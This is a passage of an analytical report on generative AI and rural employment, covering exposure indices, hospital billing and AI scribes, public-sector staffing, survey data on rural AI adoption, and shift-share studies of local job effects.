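A high score also may not mean that a job will soon change. Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not tested their scores against actual automation. The scores correlate at 0.91 with the Eloundou ratings overall, but mostly because the two agree on physical tasks. Among tasks that pass the digital test, the correlation falls to 0.38, and the correlation with the human version of the ratings is slightly negative. Either the new index captures something the old one misses, or some of the difference is noise.

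Developers have more reason to build a training environment for work that many employers need done in the same way, because they pay to build it only once. A control system used at hundreds of plants is a better prospect than a single old plant with its own quirks. Regulators or insurers may also insist that a person stay at the controls.

### Effects through other businesses

In a farming or oil county, AI may reach more people through the businesses that serve farms and wells than through the farms and wells themselves. Rural lenders and crop insurers employ people to check credit and process claims, and grain elevators and meat plants employ people to take orders and run payroll. On the reinforcement-learning index, order clerks score 74, payroll clerks 75, credit clerks 71 and insurance claims clerks 70, all among the ten highest scores. A county's exposure score includes these jobs if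 they are in the county, but readers who see them listed as office work may not realize how many depend on agriculture.

The plant floor is different because the work there is physical. Onel and colleagues describe patents for robots that sort and pack alongside people. In a town with one packing plant, such robots could matter more than any change on the surrounding farms.

Equipment and seed dealers' customers began moving online before generative AI. Half of US farms bought supplies online in 2025, up from 32 percent in 2023, according to USDA. Some of those orders probably went through local dealers' websites, and others to warehouses in other states. An AI tool that compares prices would make it easier to shop around. But AgWeb's *Farm Business In 2026* (2026) concludes from the Bushel survey that farmers want easier business dealings and don't want to replace their advisers with algorithms.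 Dealers' mechanics may gain work if farms buy more robots.

When a company's head office is far from its operations, AI can cut jobs in one place and add them in another. If AI lets an oil company in Dallas manage with fewer analysts, the layoffs are in Dallas, and cheaper wells may mean more drilling jobs in the rural county where the oil is. Small towns can also lose jobs this way. A regional bank might automate its loan paperwork at headquarters and close its small-town back office.

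### Too low, too high or too early?

The indices may understate the effects on agriculture and extraction, mainly because of what they leave out. Most farm AI patents concern prediction, sensing or control, and very few concern language. Robots could change physical jobs that score near the bottom for language models. Farm operators, who do most of the exposed paperwork, are largely missing from the local figures. Control-room work that AI may learn to do scores low in the older ratings.

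Other evidence suggests that the effects are small. More than half of the farmers in one survey saw no meaningful benefit from AI, and most small oil producers expect it to save them nothing on new wells over five years. Exposure to AI also rarely threatens jobs on farms. A rancher who saves five hours of paperwork a week by using a chatbot can spend them on the herd, whereas an employer may cut the paid hours of a clerk who saves the same time.

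The language-model scores seem about right for field and rig workers as measures of exposure to language models alone. They are too low for farm operators and some plant operators, although few of those jobs are at immediate risk. The scores are also too low for physical work as measures of exposure to all kinds of AI, and they don't show when robots will arrive. A farmer can start using a chatbot right away, but a robot harvester has to handle mud and uneven fruit and cost less than the farm's existing machines and workers.

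The timing will probably also differ between crops. Grain farms mechanized most of their hand labor long ago, so new automation can replace few workers, even in North Dakota, where half the farms use precision agriculture. Fruit and vegetable growers still need large crews and often struggle to hire them. Once robots work well enough, these growers will have the strongest reason to buy them, and their counties have the most farm jobs to lose.

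## Do the indices misstate the effects on healthcare and public employment?

Healthcare and government each employ more rural people than farming does. The indices cover most of their work, so the main question is whether a high score leads to lost jobs. So far, the scores appear to overstate how many jobs AI itself removes, because vacancies, licensing and staffing rules limit job cuts when AI speeds up a task. The scores also miss two ways small places lose this work. A hospital can outsource its billing to a company in another state, and lawmakers can cut funding for nursing assistants, bus drivers and road crews, whose scores are low.

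### Bedside work and office work

Much of a hospital's exposure comes from its offices, because clerical jobs score much higher than bedside ones. Suppose a rural hospital has 200 staff. The 140 who care for patients score 0.20, the 30 who cook, clean and do repairs score 0.05, and the 30 in billing, records and scheduling score 0.60 (the scores are invented). The hospital's average is 0.24, and office staff account for 38 percent of the exposure although they are 15 percent of the workforce.

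If the hospital eliminates ten of the office jobs, its exposure score falls to 0.22. A hospital that has already lost exposed jobs therefore looks safer than one that still has them.

The most exposed office staff include medical coders, who read patients' records and choose the standard codes that go on insurance claims. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit agency, reports that coders already widely use software that suggests codes for them to check. Newer tools can assign codes on their own, which could make coders faster or replace them. One developer told the agency that its tool was more than 95 percent accurate in a five-hospital system and saved the emergency departments over $1 million a year in coding costs, but GAO found few independent studies of accuracy.

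Doctors and nurses also have some exposed work, but less than the coders do. According to GAO, US clinicians work 57 hours a week on average and spend 7 of them on administration. Even a tool that did all of it would free only about 12 percent of their week.

### AI in rural and urban hospitals

Hospitals use two broad kinds of AI. Predictive AI estimates, for example, which inpatients are likely to get worse or who will miss an appointment. Generative AI, the kind most exposure indices concern, drafts notes, messages and billing codes. Rural hospitals lagged in using both in 2024 (American Hospital Association, *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap*, 2025; Everson, Nong and Richwine, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, 2025).

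| Type of hospital | Using predictive AI, 2024 (%) | Using generative AI inside the records system, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 56 | 25.4 |
| Urban | 81 | 35.5 |
| Critical access | 50 | 24.0 |
| All others | 80 | 34.7 |
| Independent | 37 | 16.3 |
| Part of a multihospital system | 86 | 38.5 |

The widest gaps in generative AI use are between independent hospitals and those that belong to a system. Use also varies by ownership. Everson and colleagues found generative AI in 17 percent of hospitals run by state or local governments and 41 percent of nonprofit ones.

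*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals using generative AI within their electronic records systems roughly doubled, from 31.5 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025. Including tools outside those systems, which the 2024 figures leave out, the 2025 share was 77 percent. The most common use was AI note-taking, at 73 percent of hospitals. Forty-five percent used generative AI to suggest billing codes and 30 percent to prepare requests for insurers' approval.

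Richwine and colleagues count every hospital outside a metropolitan area as rural. Comparing hospitals with similar size, ownership, finances and software, they found no significant difference in generative AI use between rural and urban hospitals, or between critical access hospitals and others. Hospitals that belonged to a system were 16 percentage points more likely to use generative AI, and those with software from Epic, the leading supplier of electronic records, were 20 points more likely.

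Location itself is therefore probably not the obstacle. But this comparison does not show that rural hospitals have caught up, because it holds constant things many of them lack, such as a parent system or healthy finances. A small independent hospital in a farm county may still be well behind.

Rural hospitals may also use AI for fewer purposes. Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, counted how many of eight generative AI functions each hospital used in 2025. Rural hospitals used about half a function fewer than similar urban ones. The difference disappeared when they counted a function only if the hospital had tools for it from two kinds of supplier. Chen and Yan also warn that some of their results may be due to chance.

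A hospital counts as an AI user even if only some of its staff use the tools. GAO cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026, far below the share of hospitals that have such tools.

### How much time it saves

The best measurements come from large hospitals. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study that followed more than 1,800 clinicians with AI scribes, which record a visit and draft the note, and 6,770 colleagues without them. The scribes cut documentation time by 16 minutes a day, or 10 percent. Clinicians with scribes saw half an additional patient a week, which brought in $167 a month for each clinician. Only 32 percent of them used the scribe in more than half of their visits, and that group saved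 about three times as much documentation time.

Rural hospitals claim much larger time savings. In the American Hospital Association's *Rural Hospitals and the AI Advantage* (2026), the chief executive of Central Montana Medical Center says clinicians report getting two hours a day back. Clinicians there may have had more paperwork, but the two-hour figure is a remark in a report sponsored by a billing company, while the 16-minute figure comes from a study with a comparison group.

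If the measured time savings hold in a rural clinic with five clinicians, together they would save 80 minutes a day, a sixth of an eight-hour shift. That isn't enough to eliminate a job, but it might let the clinic see two or three more patients a week.

The evidence on billing concerns money more than time. The American Hospital Association cites an analysis that links automated claims review to 20 to 30 percent fewer refusals by insurers. If a hospital loses $1.2 million a year to refused claims, cutting that by a quarter would bring in $300,000, enough to employ three nurses at $100,000 each including benefits. AI would then raise demand for bedside staff, whose exposure scores are low, even if the billing office shrinks. The gain lasts only while insurers keep paying, and GAO notes that claims listing more diagnoses and services could also raise costs for insurers, patients and taxpayers.

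### What slows job loss

Vacancies probably do the most to limit job losses. When AI does the work of someone a hospital cannot hire, nobody loses a job. The technology publisher TechTarget cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate of about 14,200 openings a year for medical coders through 2033, as current coders leave. At UMass Memorial in Massachusetts, AI codes the simpler procedures and people code the complicated ones, according to HFMA, the association of hospital finance managers.

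Sanford Health, which runs hospitals and clinics across the upper Midwest, was short of staff to book appointments, so it introduced an AI agent that contacts patients about follow-up visits. The share of patients Sanford reached rose from 40 to 56 percent. Sanford describes the agent as an addition to its scheduling team, but the American Hospital Association's account does not include staff numbers before and after, so it cannot show whether Sanford would otherwise have hired more people.

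A town loses jobs when employers fill vacancies with software, even if nobody is laid off. Twenter (2026), in *Dartmouth Health lays off 124, cuts 303 open positions*, reports on a New Hampshire hospital system that was losing money. Seventy-one percent of the positions it cut were vacant. Rising costs led to the cuts, and there is no sign that AI played a part, but a hospital that needed fewer people because of AI could also cut vacant positions. Current staff would keep their jobs, while new graduates would find fewer openings.

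Licensing protects jobs that involve clinical decisions. In California, for example, only licensed professionals may diagnose and treat patients, so an AI scribe can draft the note but a clinician must decide on the treatment. Licensing gives less protection to licensed workers in paperwork jobs. In *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them*, The Real News Network reports that a Bronx hospital planned to eliminate 12 nurses' posts in utilization review, which checks whether insurers will cover a patient's care. The hospital called the software it uses nonclinical and did not say whether it includes AI.

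Liability also slows change. An inaccurate note can harm a patient, and a wrong code can lead an insurer to pay too much or too little. The hospital remains responsible for the claim, so it has a reason to keep staff who can check the software's work. How many it needs depends on the software's error rate, which independent researchers have hardly measured in rural hospitals.

### What speeds it up

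Much hospital office work can be done elsewhere. Medical coders can work from anywhere, and according to HFMA, hospitals now compete for them nationally. This helps a small-town coder who finds a remote job with a city hospital, but it also lets the local hospital send the work away, as several have.

VTDigger's *Dartmouth Health cuts 51 positions in transition to Conifer Health Solutions* (2026) reports that Dartmouth Health will outsource health records management to a Texas-based company, with the cuts due around January 10, 2027. In northern New York, Rochester Regional Health decided to eliminate coding jobs at its Canton-Potsdam and Gouverneur hospitals, affecting 22 union members. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems cutting IT jobs, coding roles* (2026) adds that more than 1,000 people signed a petition against the layoffs and the outsourcing plan.

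An earlier case shows how AI can contribute to hospital job losses even when the hospital doesn't buy any. *Oregon hospital plans layoffs amid RCM outsourcing*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Bay Area Hospital in Coos Bay, on the Oregon coast, cut 27 positions when it outsourced billing. The hospital could not find enough qualified people locally, had to compete with remote employers and lacked the money for new software. Its chief financial officer listed AI among the tools that vendors could offer.

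Poor finances can delay AI-related job losses at a hospital or cause them. GAO expects costs to keep some hospitals from adopting AI scribes and coding tools, which would delay job losses. But a hospital that can't afford the software may outsource its whole billing department to a company that can. The billing staff would then lose their jobs even though the hospital never adopted AI.

The job cuts in these cases are measured, but AI's share in them is inferred. Hospitals outsourced billing long before generative AI, and a vendor may save money through lower wages, larger teams or better software. AI probably makes outsourcing more attractive, because a large vendor can spread the cost of a tool over many hospitals. The cases also come from news reports, which cover layoffs more often than decisions to keep a billing office open.

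National figures show no sign of a wave of AI layoffs at hospitals. Becker's ASC Review's *Hospital layoffs by the numbers* (2026) counted 45 hospitals that announced cuts through July 2026, down from 59 in the same months of 2025. Disclosed cuts fell from about 13,850 positions to 5,800. One closure and one very large round of cuts made up about 4,150 of the 2025 total, but the number falls even without them. The count is weak evidence about AI because hospitals may have cut less for financial reasons, and it leaves out vacancies they chose not to fill. It does rule out a large rise in announced layoffs while generative AI spread through most hospitals.

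### Schools, town halls, prisons and agencies

Public employers have the same split between office and hands-on work, but budgets and law determine most of their staffing. The table sorts typical tasks by whether language models can do them. This sorting is a judgment based on the kinds of work involved, not a survey.

| Employer | Work that language models can speed up | Work that needs a person on site | What mainly sets the number of jobs |
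|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Lesson plans, letters home, special-education paperwork | Teaching and supervising children, driving buses, cooking | Enrollment, state aid, class-size rules |
| County and town offices | Minutes, permits, bookkeeping | Policing, road repair, running elections | Local taxes, state grants, posts required by law |
| Prisons | Incident reports, case files, shift schedules | Guarding and escorting prisoners | Number of prisoners, posts on each shift |
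| State agencies | Benefit applications, licensing, phone inquiries | Inspections, highway work, home visits | The legislature's budget |
| Federal agencies | Claims, correspondence, grant paperwork | Park and forest work, delivering mail | Congress's budget and decisions about field offices |

Speeding up a task may not reduce staff. In a prison, for example, one guard post covered around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or a little over four people working 40 hours each. Holidays and sick leave bring the number to about five. If AI drafts incident reports, officers save some time, but the post still needs about five people. Cameras that detect fights or falls could reduce the number of posts, but the language-model indices do not cover them.

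Bick and colleagues found that special education teachers use AI much more than their exposure scores predict. Much of these teachers' paperwork comes from a federal requirement for a written plan for each child who qualifies. AI can speed up that writing, but the children still need to be taught. If it saved each teacher five hours a week, a district would probably let teachers keep the time, especially if it already had trouble hiring.

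Digital Planet projects a loss of 8.3 percent of jobs in education, which would be about eight people in a hypothetical rural district with 100 staff. If the district has 50 teachers, 25 classroom aides, 15 drivers, cooks and custodians, and 10 office staff and administrators, it could cut eight jobs only by removing nearly the whole office or cutting people who work with children. The national figure is probably too high for this district because it includes universities, where a larger share of staff do research and office work.

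Small offices also have trouble turning saved hours into fewer jobs. If AI saved each municipal clerk a fifth of the working week, a city with ten clerks could manage with eight. A town with one clerk would still need one, and many states require each town or county to have certain officers, such as a clerk or a sheriff. The town could cut the clerk's hours, add duties, or share a clerk with a neighboring town. Sharing is the most likely of these to reduce the number of jobs, and it depends on local politics as much as on software.

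### Do small governments use AI?

There is little evidence on how AI use varies with town size. In spring 2024 the International City/County Management Association received responses from 635 local governments for *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*. Of these, 48 percent considered AI a low priority and fewer than 6 percent considered it a high priority.

The results for the smallest places look very different. According to Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (2026), 92 percent of surveyed municipalities with fewer than 5,000 people used AI and 83 percent called it a priority. Those shares come from only 12 towns, about 11 of which used AI and 10 of which called it a priority, so the margin of error is more than 27 points. Route Fifty also points out that all 12 had professional managers who cared enough to answer a survey about AI.

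The count of 12 seems inconsistent with ICMA's report that just under 10 percent of its respondents came from places with fewer than 2,500 people, which would be about 60 governments. The 12 may be only those that answered particular questions. Either way, the survey cannot show whether small towns use AI more or less than cities do.

Another survey, by the University of Pittsburgh's cyber policy institute and a training organization for local governments, covered slightly larger places. Its 35 respondents were mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Tech Policy Press' *AI reached local governments before policy did* reports that AI use was already common among them. The respondents volunteered, and the sample is not nationally representative.

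A government may use AI even if most of its staff do not. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a review of surveys in which 22 percent of public service workers used AI, compared with at least 84 percent of programmers.

In a later ICMA article, 63 percent of municipal respondents named limited expertise or staffing as the biggest obstacle to using more AI, ahead of funding at 41 percent and old computer systems at 35 percent. Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments and may have an interest in the subject, published the same text. Still, the finding makes sense for small towns, where the clerk whose work an AI tool would speed up is often the one who would have to choose, test and supervise it.

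### Unions and civil-service rules

Unions can delay AI and set conditions for its use. The University of California, Davis, health system, a public employer, had already given AI scribes to its physicians, who have no union there, when it wanted to offer them to its unionized nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* (Wright, Seaters and DeLemos, 2026) explains that state law required the health system to negotiate in good faith over changes in working conditions.

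The unions worried that the hospital would use recordings to monitor or discipline staff and that the scribe software would make clinical decisions. After an 11-week trial with 15 people, the unions agreed to wider use. The hospital kept the scribe optional and said that it would not use recordings for routine monitoring. Staff in the trial averaged 6 minutes per note, compared with 14 minutes for colleagues without the scribe. The difference is a poor estimate of time saved because the trial group worked in primary care and the others in specialties such as pediatrics and surgery.

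In this case bargaining changed how the employer introduced AI, and the trial did not test whether the scribe would reduce staff. The same issues, staffing and AI, were central to nurses' contract talks at the hospital in Plattsburgh, a small city in northern New York, according to WAMC's *Staffing, AI use key issues as nurses, Plattsburgh medical center negotiate contract* (2026).

Unions have a harder time stopping outsourcing once the employer has decided on it. At Canton-Potsdam Hospital, the union's petition came after Rochester Regional had planned the layoffs. The docket *03 CA 383026* from the NLRB, the federal agency that handles private-sector labor disputes, lists a union charge that the hospital subcontracted work and changed the contract without agreement. The docket does not identify the work as coding.

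Civil-service rules mainly affect who loses a job. Many public employers must consider seniority in layoffs, and some let a senior worker whose job is cut take a junior colleague's job. If AI made a records clerk's job unnecessary, the person laid off might be a newer employee in another office. The rules also make it slow to dismiss individuals, which encourages employers to shrink by not replacing people who retire. Legislatures can still cut an agency's budget. These points are inferred from how the rules generally work, and nobody has measured how much the rules slow AI's effect on rural public jobs.

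### When the money runs out

Public funding affects bedside and outdoor jobs that have little exposure to AI. Rural hospitals depend heavily on Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes, and Medicare, which mainly covers older people. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 federal tax and spending law, reduces Medicaid funding but provides $10 billion a year through 2030 for rural health. WAMC's *Health care workers express growing concerns about the future of rural health* (2025) cites a report in which New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, calls it "unclear" whether the money will make up for the cuts.

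Some hospitals already cite the coming Medicaid cuts when they lay off staff. Blue Mountain Hospital District in John Day, Oregon, laid off nine people, four of them clinical staff, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oregon hospital announces layoffs, citing One Big Beautiful Bill*. The hospital blamed operating losses, low patient numbers, higher costs and the expected cuts. OPB's *'I didn't get into healthcare to watch it disappear'* (2026) reports that the next nearest hospital is 90 miles away and that longtime doctors have since resigned.

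Larger systems have cut more. Asante, which runs hospitals in southern Oregon, plans to lay off at least 300 people because it expects a $50 million shortfall in 2027 (Higginbottom, 2026, *Ashland hospital plans hundreds of layoffs amid budget troubles*). An exposure index cannot predict cuts caused by a budget gap.

AI could have a similar indirect effect through taxes. States collect much of their revenue from income and sales taxes, and well-paid workers in large cities pay a large share of those taxes. These workers are also the most exposed to AI. If AI reduced their employment or pay, state revenue could fall, and states might cut aid to rural schools.

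Suppose a rural school district has a budget of $20 million, half of it from the state. If the state cuts its aid by 5 percent, the district loses $500,000, enough to pay for about seven jobs at $70,000 each, including benefits. Those jobs could belong to bus drivers, aides or teachers, even if AI had not taken over any of their work.

Rural schools could instead receive more money if AI raises profits and incomes and the state taxes them. The result depends on who gains from AI, where they live and what the state taxes. The mechanism is a deduction from how states pay for schools, and the seven jobs are only an illustration. But it means that a county with low exposure can depend on a city with high exposure for much of its public payroll.

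### A few office jobs may matter more than their number

The evidence so far supports the claim that high exposure scores overstate job loss in healthcare and public offices, at least in the short run. Hospitals adopted generative AI quickly without a rise in announced layoffs, and measured time savings have been small. Some exposed staff, including medical secretaries, use AI far less than their scores predict. The claim is weaker for billing and records staff, because a vendor can replace their department without any of them using AI.

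But the number of jobs may understate how much a town would lose. Most rural adults have no bachelor's degree, and for many of them a job in the hospital's billing office or the county courthouse may offer better pay, steadier hours and better benefits than other work they could get. Manning and Aguirre also find that the highly exposed workers who are least able to cope with losing a job are mostly clerical and administrative staff.

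Suppose a county has 2,000 jobs, of which 1,200 are open to people without a degree. Only 100 of those 1,200 pay well and come with health insurance, and 40 of the 100 are in hospital and government offices. Losing 20 of those 40 office jobs would reduce employment by 1 percent but would remove a fifth of the good jobs that most residents could hope to get. The exposure score would treat the loss of 20 poorly paid office jobs the same.

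How often this happens is unknown. Manning and Aguirre measured a pattern in national data about occupations, but the claim that courthouse and billing jobs are among a county's best is an inference. It is less likely to hold in a county with a mine or a large factory, where physical jobs may pay more. Checking it would require pay and education figures by occupation for individual counties, which the federal employer survey does not provide.

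## Has generative AI reached rural workplaces, and has it changed employment there?

People in nonmetropolitan counties use AI roughly half to two-thirds as much as people in metropolitan ones. No published study appears to have found that generative AI has changed rural employment. This is only weak evidence of no effect, because any effect so far would probably be small and the rural data are noisy.

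### Microsoft's county estimates

Microsoft's figures show that 32.9 percent of people aged 15 to 64 use AI in metropolitan counties, compared with 21.8 percent in micropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones. The figures come from county estimates that Misra and colleagues published in May 2026. Misra and colleagues define "micropolitan" as any nonmetropolitan county with 5,000 to 49,999 urban residents, which is broader than the federal definition, so their "rural" counties are only the most sparsely populated ones.

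The researchers produced the estimates in four steps:

1. They took usage records from Microsoft software, mostly on desktop and laptop computers, and calculated the share of regular users in each county who use services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. They located people by internet address.
2. They ran a statistical model that combines each county's own records with those of neighboring counties, the pattern in its state, its age mix and whether it is metropolitan, micropolitan or rural.
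3. They replaced the results for 268 of the 3,143 counties, mostly small ones, because the records there looked unreliable. Those counties got a simpler estimate from their age mix and state.
4. They adjusted every county for access to computers, smartphones and broadband, then scaled the results to match Microsoft's national figure.

The model gives more weight to a county's own records when it has more of them. Roughly speaking, its estimate is a weighted average:

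estimate = weight × county's own rate + (1 − weight) × rate predicted from similar and nearby places

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of a county's users use AI according to the records, while the prediction is 18 percent. The estimate would be 10.8 percent for a large county with a weight of 0.9 on the records, and 17.6 percent for a tiny county with a weight of 0.05. The estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, depends almost entirely on the prediction.

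Misra and colleagues tested the model by removing one state at a time and predicting its counties' figures from national patterns. The predictions were off by 2 points on average and correlated at 0.88 with the full estimates. But the test covered only 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 regular users each, so it provides little evidence of the model's accuracy in the smallest places. The researchers also adjusted both sets of figures for devices and broadband in the same way, which probably made them agree more closely.

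The records also miss most AI use on phones, and the adjustment for this is approximate, so the estimates may be too low for rural people who rely on phones. Microsoft's users may also differ from other people, and no independent county data exist to check the results.

These figures cover all AI use, including schoolwork and personal questions, so they do not measure how far AI has spread in workplaces. A college town can rank near the top even if few of its employers have adopted AI.

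The May county estimates are probably still the latest, since newer figures exist only for whole countries. Microsoft's September 2026 report covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). It puts US AI use at 33.0 percent in the second quarter, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

### How many rural businesses use AI

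The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Firms in Focus* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of rural and urban employers, based on the regional banks' survey of firms with fewer than 500 employees from September to November 2025. Among firms that answered the AI questions, a third of rural firms (about 216 of 648) used AI, compared with 44 percent of urban firms (2,015 of 4,600). About 46 percent of the rural firms and 34 percent of the urban ones neither used AI nor planned to. These shares are approximate because they are based on unweighted counts of the firms that answered follow-up questions.

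Rural firms were therefore about three-quarters as likely as urban ones to use AI, a smaller gap than Microsoft found among individuals. The two gaps may differ partly because the sources define "rural" differently. The Federal Reserve banks also defined AI broadly, including features of software that a firm already had, so a feed store whose accounting program sorts receipts automatically could count as a user.

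The Census Bureau runs a larger business survey with a narrower question, but publishes the results by state and industry, not by rural and urban area. Figures from before and after November 2025 are not comparable because the bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Reported use rose from about 10 percent in late 2025 to 20 percent in early 2026, according to *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), but most of that increase probably came from the new wording.

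Garcia Luna of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that about 18 percent of businesses use AI across Minnesota, Montana and the Dakotas. Minnesota's share is 20 percent, so the other three states average about 17 percent, not far below the national figure. But Microsoft lists Montana among the states where the fewest people use AI. State business figures may mostly describe firms in cities such as Billings and Sioux Falls, so they are a poor guide to small towns.

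The survey's industry figures are more useful for rural areas. Fewer than 10 percent of firms in agriculture, construction, transportation, and hotels and restaurants use AI. The share is about 12 percent in manufacturing and 20 percent in health care, compared with nearly 40 percent in information and professional services. The health care figure is far below the share of hospitals that use generative AI, probably because most health care firms are small practices.

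The share of firms that use AI is lower than the share of people who work at them, because large firms adopt it more often. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same Census survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms had 32 percent of the jobs. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, including some that had not adopted it themselves. A survey of employers could miss a clerk in a small county office who uses a chatbot to draft letters.

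### Why rural people use AI less

Nonmetropolitan and metropolitan areas differ more in their use of generative AI than in their exposure to it. Brookings puts exposure in nonmetropolitan areas about a seventh below the metropolitan level. Microsoft estimates that use is lower by a third in micropolitan counties and by half in rural ones. The mix of jobs therefore probably explains only part of the gap in use.

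A rough calculation suggests that differences in remote-capable work explain only part of the gap of nearly 17 points that Microsoft found between metropolitan and rural AI use. Gallup found in 2025 that 66 percent of employees whose jobs could be done remotely used AI at work, compared with 32 percent of other employees. If, hypothetically, 30 percent of rural jobs and 45 percent of metropolitan jobs could be done remotely, AI use would be 42 percent in rural areas and 47 percent in metropolitan ones, a gap of only 5 points. A 17-point gap would require the shares of remote-capable jobs to differ by about 50 points, which is implausible. The comparison is rough because Gallup measures use at work and Microsoft measures all use.

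Age is another likely cause, since many rural counties have few young adults. Microsoft reports average use of 28.6 percent in counties with many residents aged 18 to 24 and 20.3 percent in others. Among counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents, 13 of the 15 with the highest use are in the top 5 percent for their share of young adults, and many have a college nearby. The evidence is weaker for small counties because Microsoft used age to predict AI use there, so a link between the two would be circular.

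Slow or missing internet service would plausibly limit AI use, but Microsoft adjusted its estimates for broadband, so a low estimate of AI use in a poorly connected county partly reflects the adjustment. Measuring the effect of broadband would require data that haven't been adjusted for it, such as a survey that asks people about both their internet service and their AI use.

Microsoft's model did not include industry, so the relationship between industry and AI use is better evidence, at least in counties with enough records of their own. Misra and colleagues found lower use in counties with more manufacturing, farming, construction and mining, and higher use in those with more professional services, information, finance and health care. This held after they accounted for age, income and type of county, though they don't claim that industry causes the difference.

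A farming or oil county can have high AI use if it is part of a metropolitan area. BizWest's *AI adoption in Boulder Valley, Northern Colorado among state's highest* (2026) reports high use in all four counties of its region, including Weld County, a major producer of cattle and oil that also has a university and many commuters.

Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) attributes part of the adoption gap to lower trust in AI in rural areas. Among the businesses in the Federal Reserve banks' survey that have no plans to use AI, the most common reason is that it does not apply to their work. Some owners are probably right, but others may not yet have seen that it could help them write estimates and invoices, which even a roofing company does.

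County data on job advertisements also point to education. Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues (2025), in *Local Heterogeneity in Artificial Intelligence Jobs Over Time and Space*, measured the share of advertisements that listed AI skills from 2014 to 2023. Demand for AI skills rose as a county's share of workers with bachelor's degrees rose. Growth in manufacturing was associated with lower demand.

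Figures for small counties in these data need care. In the average county, 0.45 percent of job advertisements asked for AI skills, but Slope County, North Dakota, ranked first at 10 percent, ahead of Silicon Valley's Santa Clara County. Slope County has fewer than 1,000 residents, so a handful of advertisements could produce that figure. Most of the period covered also predates generative AI, and an employer can use a chatbot without advertising for AI skills.

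### How economists look for effects on local employment

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on employment by comparing places that use more of it with places that use less. They rarely know how many local firms use AI, and even if they did, a simple comparison could mislead them. A growing city might hire more people and buy more AI software, and AI would then appear to create jobs that came from the growth.

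Many studies therefore use a shift-share method, which predicts local AI use from the industries a place had before AI spread:

predicted local AI use = Σ (industry's earlier share of local jobs × industry's national AI use)

The local job shares are the "share" in the name, and the national change in technology is the "shift". The arithmetic is the same as for a local exposure score, except that AI use by industry replaces exposure scores by occupation. The table shows the calculation for two invented places. Its national figures are rounded from the Census survey, except the farming figure, which is a guess consistent with the survey.

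| Industry | Firms using AI nationally | Rural county's share of jobs | Rural points | City's share of jobs | City points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and professional services | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 50% | 20.0 |
| Health care | 20% | 30% | 6.0 | 30% | 6.0 |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 30% | 3.6 | 15% | 1.8 |
| Farming | 8% | 30% | 2.4 | 5% | 0.4 |
| Total | | 100% | 16.0 | 100% | 28.2 |

Suppose employment then grows by 3 percent in the rural county and 1.8 percent in the city. Predicted AI use is 12.2 points higher in the city and growth is 1.2 points lower, so each extra point of AI use goes with about 0.1 points less growth. A real study estimates this relationship across hundreds of places and accounts for other differences between them, such as education and age.

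Researchers often add another safeguard, called an instrument. They predict local AI use a second time, from even older job shares and AI use in other countries, and rely only on the variation in local use that this prediction explains. A hiring boom in Texas in 2018, for example, could not have changed the state's industries in 1990 or the use of AI in Germany.

One main weakness of the method is that it assumes a place's old industries affect its recent job growth only through AI, once the study has accounted for other differences. A rise in interest rates that hurts white-collar employers would break that assumption.

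Comparing places also measures only how they did relative to one another. If AI raised employment by 2 percent everywhere, the comparison would not change. Effects that cross county lines cause a related problem. A county can lose jobs through outsourced hospital billing, for example, even if no employer there uses AI.

### What studies of local employment have found

The most detailed study of this kind, Huang's *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI before ChatGPT. Huang compared 722 US commuting zones from 2010 to 2021, defining AI as machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated vehicles that move goods around factories and warehouses. Huang predicted each zone's AI use from its 2010 industry mix, and instrumented that prediction with the zone's 1990 industry mix and AI use by industry in the European Union.

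Huang estimates that the employed share of the population fell by 1.25 percentage points more, and average pay by 3 percent more, in a zone at the 75th percentile of predicted AI use than in one at the 25th. The losses were largest in manufacturing and low-skill services, among middle-skill workers, and among the youngest and oldest, and they were larger for men than for women.

This pattern looks more like the effects of earlier automation than what the generative AI indices would predict. That could be a concern for rural areas, but Huang's abstract and main results don't show whether the rural part of a commuting zone lost more. They cover commuting zones in general, and a zone can combine a city with the farm counties around it.

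Huang found that predicted AI use did not explain changes in employment and pay between 1980 and 2010, which suggests that the more exposed zones were not already in long-term decline. The main findings held when the study period ended in 2019, before the pandemic, and the estimates account for industrial robots and import competition. Huang also reports that Bonfiglioli and colleagues, using growth in AI-related occupations as their measure, found larger job losses in more exposed zones.

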